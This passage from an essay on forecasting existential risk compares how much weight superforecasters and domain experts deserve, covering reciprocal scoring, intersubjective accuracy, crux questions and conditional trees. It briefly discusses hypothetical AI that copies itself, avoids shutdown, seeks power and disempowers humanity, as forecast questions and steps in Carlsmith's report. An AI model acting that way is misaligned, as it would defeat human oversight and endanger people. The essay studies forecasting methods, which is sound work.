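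If this null result comes from all 169 participants, the 95% interval around a correlation of zero runs from about −0.15 to 0.15, which rules out a strong relationship between scores and beliefs. A modest relationship between skill and beliefs is still possible, because scores on 38 questions are a noisy measure of skill. If luck accounted for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of −0.2 would appear as about −0.14, and the test could easily miss it.

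The test compares short-run accuracy with beliefs about 2100, but the argument for superforecasters concerns accuracy about 2100, which nobody can measure yet. If skill carried over completely, skilled participants' estimates would gather around the true risk. The correlation between short-run accuracy and estimated risk would then be negative if the true risk were far below the typical answer, but zero if it were near the typical answer. In the second case, the sign of carry-over would be closer agreement among the most accurate participants, so the spread of their answers might be more informative than the median.

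Given the null result, giving more weight to the individuals who scored best on the resolved questions would hardly change the pooled estimate of long-term risk, whereas moving w from 0 to 1 changes the estimate for AI extinction almost eightfold. The extra weight on superforecasters therefore has to be justified by their older record, because their recent accuracy in the tournament doesn't support it.

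Karger had expected this outcome. He told Rodriguez that participants who disagreed about long-term risk had made surprisingly similar short-run forecasts. When the institute compared the most worried third with the least worried third, their medians on most short-run questions hardly differed. His explanation is that an exponential curve looks much like a flat line at first. If both groups make roughly the same forecasts for 2024, that year's results can't be used to tell which group is right about 2100.

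### Scoring forecasters against one another

If the outcome will never be available for scoring, one alternative is to score people on how well they predict each other. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records.
2. Divide them into two teams that can't communicate.
3. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other team.
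4. Pay each person more the closer the prediction is to that median.

The scores are available as soon as both teams have answered, even if the question is about the next century. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the most accurate answer a Schelling point, meaning a choice people settle on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it. The hope is that teams that can't coordinate will aim for the truth for this reason.

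Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can settle on more than one answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these is an equilibrium, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious work, and everyone who does the work expects to reach the same answer, only 500 million is still an equilibrium. This is why the method needs forecasters with a reputation for effort.

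Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical model, in which a forecaster cares both about the truth, θ, and about a prize for being close to the average of everyone's forecasts. The best forecast is then

$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[\bar f]}{\alpha + \pi}$$

where E[θ] is the forecaster's own best estimate, E[f̄] is the average the forecaster expects from the others, α measures how much the truth matters to the forecaster, and π is the size of the prize. In the model, people start with no shared information, and each gets one unbiased clue. A forecaster's best guess about the truth is then also the best guess about the average, so the prize doesn't distort the answer.

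The conclusion changes if everyone has already seen the same published figure. Suppose that figure is 5%, one forecaster's own research points to 1%, and the two deserve equal weight. The honest answer is 3%. If the forecaster cares equally about the truth and the prize, and expects others to reason the same way, the best answer is about 3.7%. If forecasters care only about the prize, they should all say 5%, and their own research has no effect on their answers. This is a concern for existential risk, where a few estimates are widely known.

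Karger and colleagues discuss several ways the method can fail, including laziness and friends on opposite teams who agree on an answer. They also worry that people will ignore information they think the other team lacks, and they propose large teams as the remedy. If each person has a 10% chance of finding an article, the chance that nobody on a team of 50 finds it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so people can reasonably assume the other team knows about it.

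### The experiments

To test the method on questions that would resolve, Karger and colleagues recruited members of the public online in June 2021. After exclusions, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, which were told that $100 prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, to those whose forecasts were closest to a superforecaster panel's, or to people drawn by lottery. Another 17 superforecasters answered the questions and were offered prizes for accuracy.

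The table gives each group's median error in standard deviations from the lottery group's mean, so lower is better. One measure uses only each person's middle estimate, and the other uses all five percentiles they gave for each quantity.

| Prizes for | People | Middle estimate | All five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Closeness to superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
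| Accuracy (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Prizes for predicting the superforecasters' answers worked as well as prizes for accuracy on middle estimates (p = 0.40) and slightly less well on the full set of percentiles (p = 0.03). Both kinds of prize clearly beat the lottery. The experiment shows that paying people to predict a good panel's answers can motivate them about as well as paying them to predict what happens. But the questions were about events less than a month away, on subjects the superforecasters were good at forecasting. Nobody knows whether their answers are an equally good target for questions about 2100.

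In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They gave a baseline and a figure for each of 13 policies or bundles, assuming immediate adoption. The difference between a policy's figure and the baseline is its estimated effect, which cannot be checked directly against any later outcome. The teams' rankings of the policies converged, and Karger and colleagues think the recommendations hold up in hindsight.

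A related method, which doesn't need two teams, scores forecasters on *intersubjective accuracy*, their closeness to the views of other forecasters. In its simplest form, it measures each person's distance from the crowd's average instead of from the outcome. This can reveal skill because the crowd's average is usually closer to the truth than most individuals are. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) tested the idea in an experiment where everyone forecast the same events at the same times. The scores were valid and reliable predictors of who would be accurate. Small groups of high scorers, and even single high scorers, were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds. These events did resolve, so this evidence also comes from the short run.

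### Skill or agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the XPT participants who best predicted other participants' views gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. If this ability, called intersubjective accuracy, reflects skill, as it did in the experiment by Himmelstein and colleagues, their lower estimates are a reason to think the risks are lower than either group's median.

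A good score against a reference group's median could also reflect agreement rather than accuracy. Suppose the true risk is 3%, the group's median is 0.4%, and two people say 0.5% and 3%. Measured against the group, the first person is off by 0.1 percentage points and the second by 2.6, although the second is exactly right. When a whole group makes the same mistake, people who share it score better. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warn that agreement between teams may come from shared misconceptions. They call intersubjective scores a silver standard, to be trusted only as far as they help predict objective outcomes.

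But simple agreement doesn't seem to explain the whole result. If people had just assumed that everyone thought as they did, the best predictors should have been those whose own answers were near a group's median. Instead, the best predictors among the superforecasters were well below their own group's median for AI extinction, and those among the AI experts were much closer to the superforecasters than to their colleagues. Perhaps people who think carefully about small probabilities are also good at predicting others' answers. But both subgroups were very small, so the pattern may be due to chance.

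Intersubjective accuracy can't determine w, because it uses a reference group's forecast in place of the truth, and the best w is always the weight that forecast already gives superforecasters. The best w is 1 if the reference is the superforecasters' median, 0 if it is the experts' median, and 0.6 if it is a mixture with 60% of the weight on superforecasters.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose checking these scores against real outcomes, a method they call shadowing. They would pair every long-run question with a companion question about what the other team will predict. As the long-run questions resolve, researchers can see whether people who did well on the companion questions also forecast the outcomes well. Karger and colleagues expect intersubjective forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary forecasts as the time horizon lengthens, but they describe this as hypothetical.

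### Looking for earlier tests

Another approach is to find questions that will resolve soon and whose answers should change people's minds about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this over eight weeks in April and May 2023 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, its adversarial collaboration between the 22 concerned and sceptical participants mentioned earlier. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Both groups looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their estimates of existential catastrophe as much as possible, and most of which would resolve by 2030.

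The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main reason they disagreed. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, though many participants said the arguments hadn't caused their changes.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For the median pair of participants, the institute expected the answer to close about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap, or roughly 5%, so the choice of w would matter nearly as much as before.

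The sceptics' numbers show why the expected change was so small. They gave this finding about a 1% chance, and it would have raised their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. An estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates one expects to hold later, weighted by their chances. If x is the sceptics' estimate after the more likely answer, then

$$0.1\% = 0.01 \times 1\% + 0.99\,x$$

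which makes x about 0.09%. In 99 cases out of 100, therefore, the sceptics expected the answer to lower their estimate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. A question can be very informative if the surprising answer arrives and still have little value in advance to someone who is nearly sure that it won't.

Many of the remaining differences will take much longer to settle. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a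 more intelligent one arrived. Questions due by 2030 are unlikely to show which starting point is better.

### Conditional trees

Finding better questions is a separate research problem. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest *conditional trees*, which divide a distant event into a sequence of earlier ones, with a probability for each branch. In a good tree, the answer to the first question changes the probabilities that follow. Their example of a bad tree begins with whether the Red Sox will win the World Series, because the probability of an AI catastrophe is the same either way.

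In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried the method on the risk of human extinction caused by AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and the risk of extinction with and without it. From these estimates, the researchers calculated each question's *value of information*, which is larger when a reasonably likely answer would change a forecaster's estimate a lot.

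In a comparison of 13 of the new questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, nine of the new ones were more informative than all ten popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025).

That is a large improvement on a very low base. The researchers expressed each question's value as a percentage of the maximum possible. The best new question, about AI causing large-scale deaths by 2050, reached 6.3%. The best one due by 2030, about AI systems depriving many people of their assets, votes or freedom of movement, reached 3.6%. The best popular question reached 0.28%. These figures are rough because they come from only eight people making quick judgments about tiny conditional probabilities. The researchers also found weak evidence that superforecasters tended to value questions about concrete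 harm, while experts preferred questions about advanced capabilities or whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI with human intentions.

A question that changes minds is a good test of w only if the two groups give it different probabilities. Some XPT questions due in 2030 do not meet this condition. For example, both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, so the result will hardly favour either. The question of whether Bostrom will affirm that artificial general intelligence exists is much better, because the groups' probabilities were far apart. Other questions due that year cover spending on computer research in the United States, labour force participation in rich countries and the share of electricity from solar and wind power.

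The 2030 results will show how accurate the forecasts were about eight years ahead, and the institute plans to compare that accuracy with accuracy in 2024 and, eventually, 2050. If the Bostrom question alone reduced w from 0.7 to 0.21, the pooled estimate for AI extinction would rise from 1.17% to about 2.45%. Even a clear result would justify that change only if being right about AI in 2030 is evidence of being right about extinction by 2100. The institute leaves open how far such results should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

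### Whom to defer to

Without a decisive test, people have to choose w by argument. The case for giving superforecasters most of the weight rests on their track record, since the alternative is often a long chain of reasoning. A reader commenting on the adversarial collaboration argues that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader takes it as a strong sign that such an argument isn't good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with a good predictive record. The reader adds that believing in AI risk can make people feel that their work is among the most important in history, while superforecasters have little to lose by admitting that a risk is 2% instead of 0.1%.

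These comments replied to another reader, who had suggested that one side's argument may be longer just because that side has to argue against precedent. Sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain how it would happen. The critic of long arguments accepts that this is probably the explanation, but objects that having the harder case to make doesn't make a side more likely to be right. The concerned participants thought the other side's case was the complex one, and said in their own summary that survival required many things to go right.

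The case for experts is strongest on new technology, where past frequencies are a poor guide and understanding the latest systems may matter more than skill with probabilities. Long-range forecasts of nuclear proliferation give this case some support. The main objection is that experts have reasons to exaggerate. Tetlock and colleagues expected proliferation experts to predict too much proliferation, since a high risk makes their profession look more important. The experts still did better than the generalists, but on a subject where later events eventually exposed false alarms, a correction that extinction forecasts lack.

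A third option is to follow the arguments, whoever makes them. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, had a chance to compare notes when Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review it in 2023. The report divides the risk by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before:

| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building advanced AI agents becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
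| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power with high impact | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three steps and much more optimistic on the last three. With a w of 0.7, and Carlsmith in the experts' place, the pooled figure is 2.2%. The most useful finding, which the pooled figure does not show, is that they disagreed most, by a factor of eight, about whether humans could stop the AI systems once the systems started causing serious trouble. That question is the place to start for someone who wants to know whether 1% or 5% is nearer the truth.

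Carlsmith moved only a little towards the superforecasters, because their written arguments weren't very persuasive and their record on long-term questions was less proven. Carlsmith had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower.

Michael Dickens believes the forecasting platforms on most subjects but considers every available aggregate unreliable on existential risk. Metaculus, for instance, gave human extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while a related series of questions implied a 12% chance that over 95% of people would die. Dickens therefore uses personal estimates, such as a 50% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, but describes them as poorly thought out.

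One objection to following the arguments is that it requires people to trust their own judgment of them, and most have neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' knowledge. In the formula, this gives no weight to either group and all of it to the reader, a third forecaster with no track record. This may be reasonable for someone who has studied the subject closely but probably isn't for a busy official, who could still read the arguments to see where the groups disagree.

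When asked in the podcast which group to trust, Karger declined to choose. He said he held strong views on these risks and that the tournament hadn't changed them much. Supporters of the superforecasters could object that refusing to choose ignores the only measured skill anyone has, and supporters of the experts could object that it treats knowledge of the technology as optional just when it matters most. Karger's answer to both is that neither group has shown it can forecast such unlikely events, so it is sensible to be more uncertain. When pressed for a bet on the short-run questions, he expected mixed results, with superforecasters ahead on some and experts perhaps ahead on AI, which is roughly what happened.

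Anyone choosing a weight is likely to be tempted to change it after seeing the results, as Rodriguez described. She would have trusted the superforecasters more beforehand, but when she saw that their estimates were lower than her own, she wanted to give the experts more weight, and this made her suspicious of herself. Fixing w in advance would have prevented the switch, but she would still have needed a reason to think her first choice was better.
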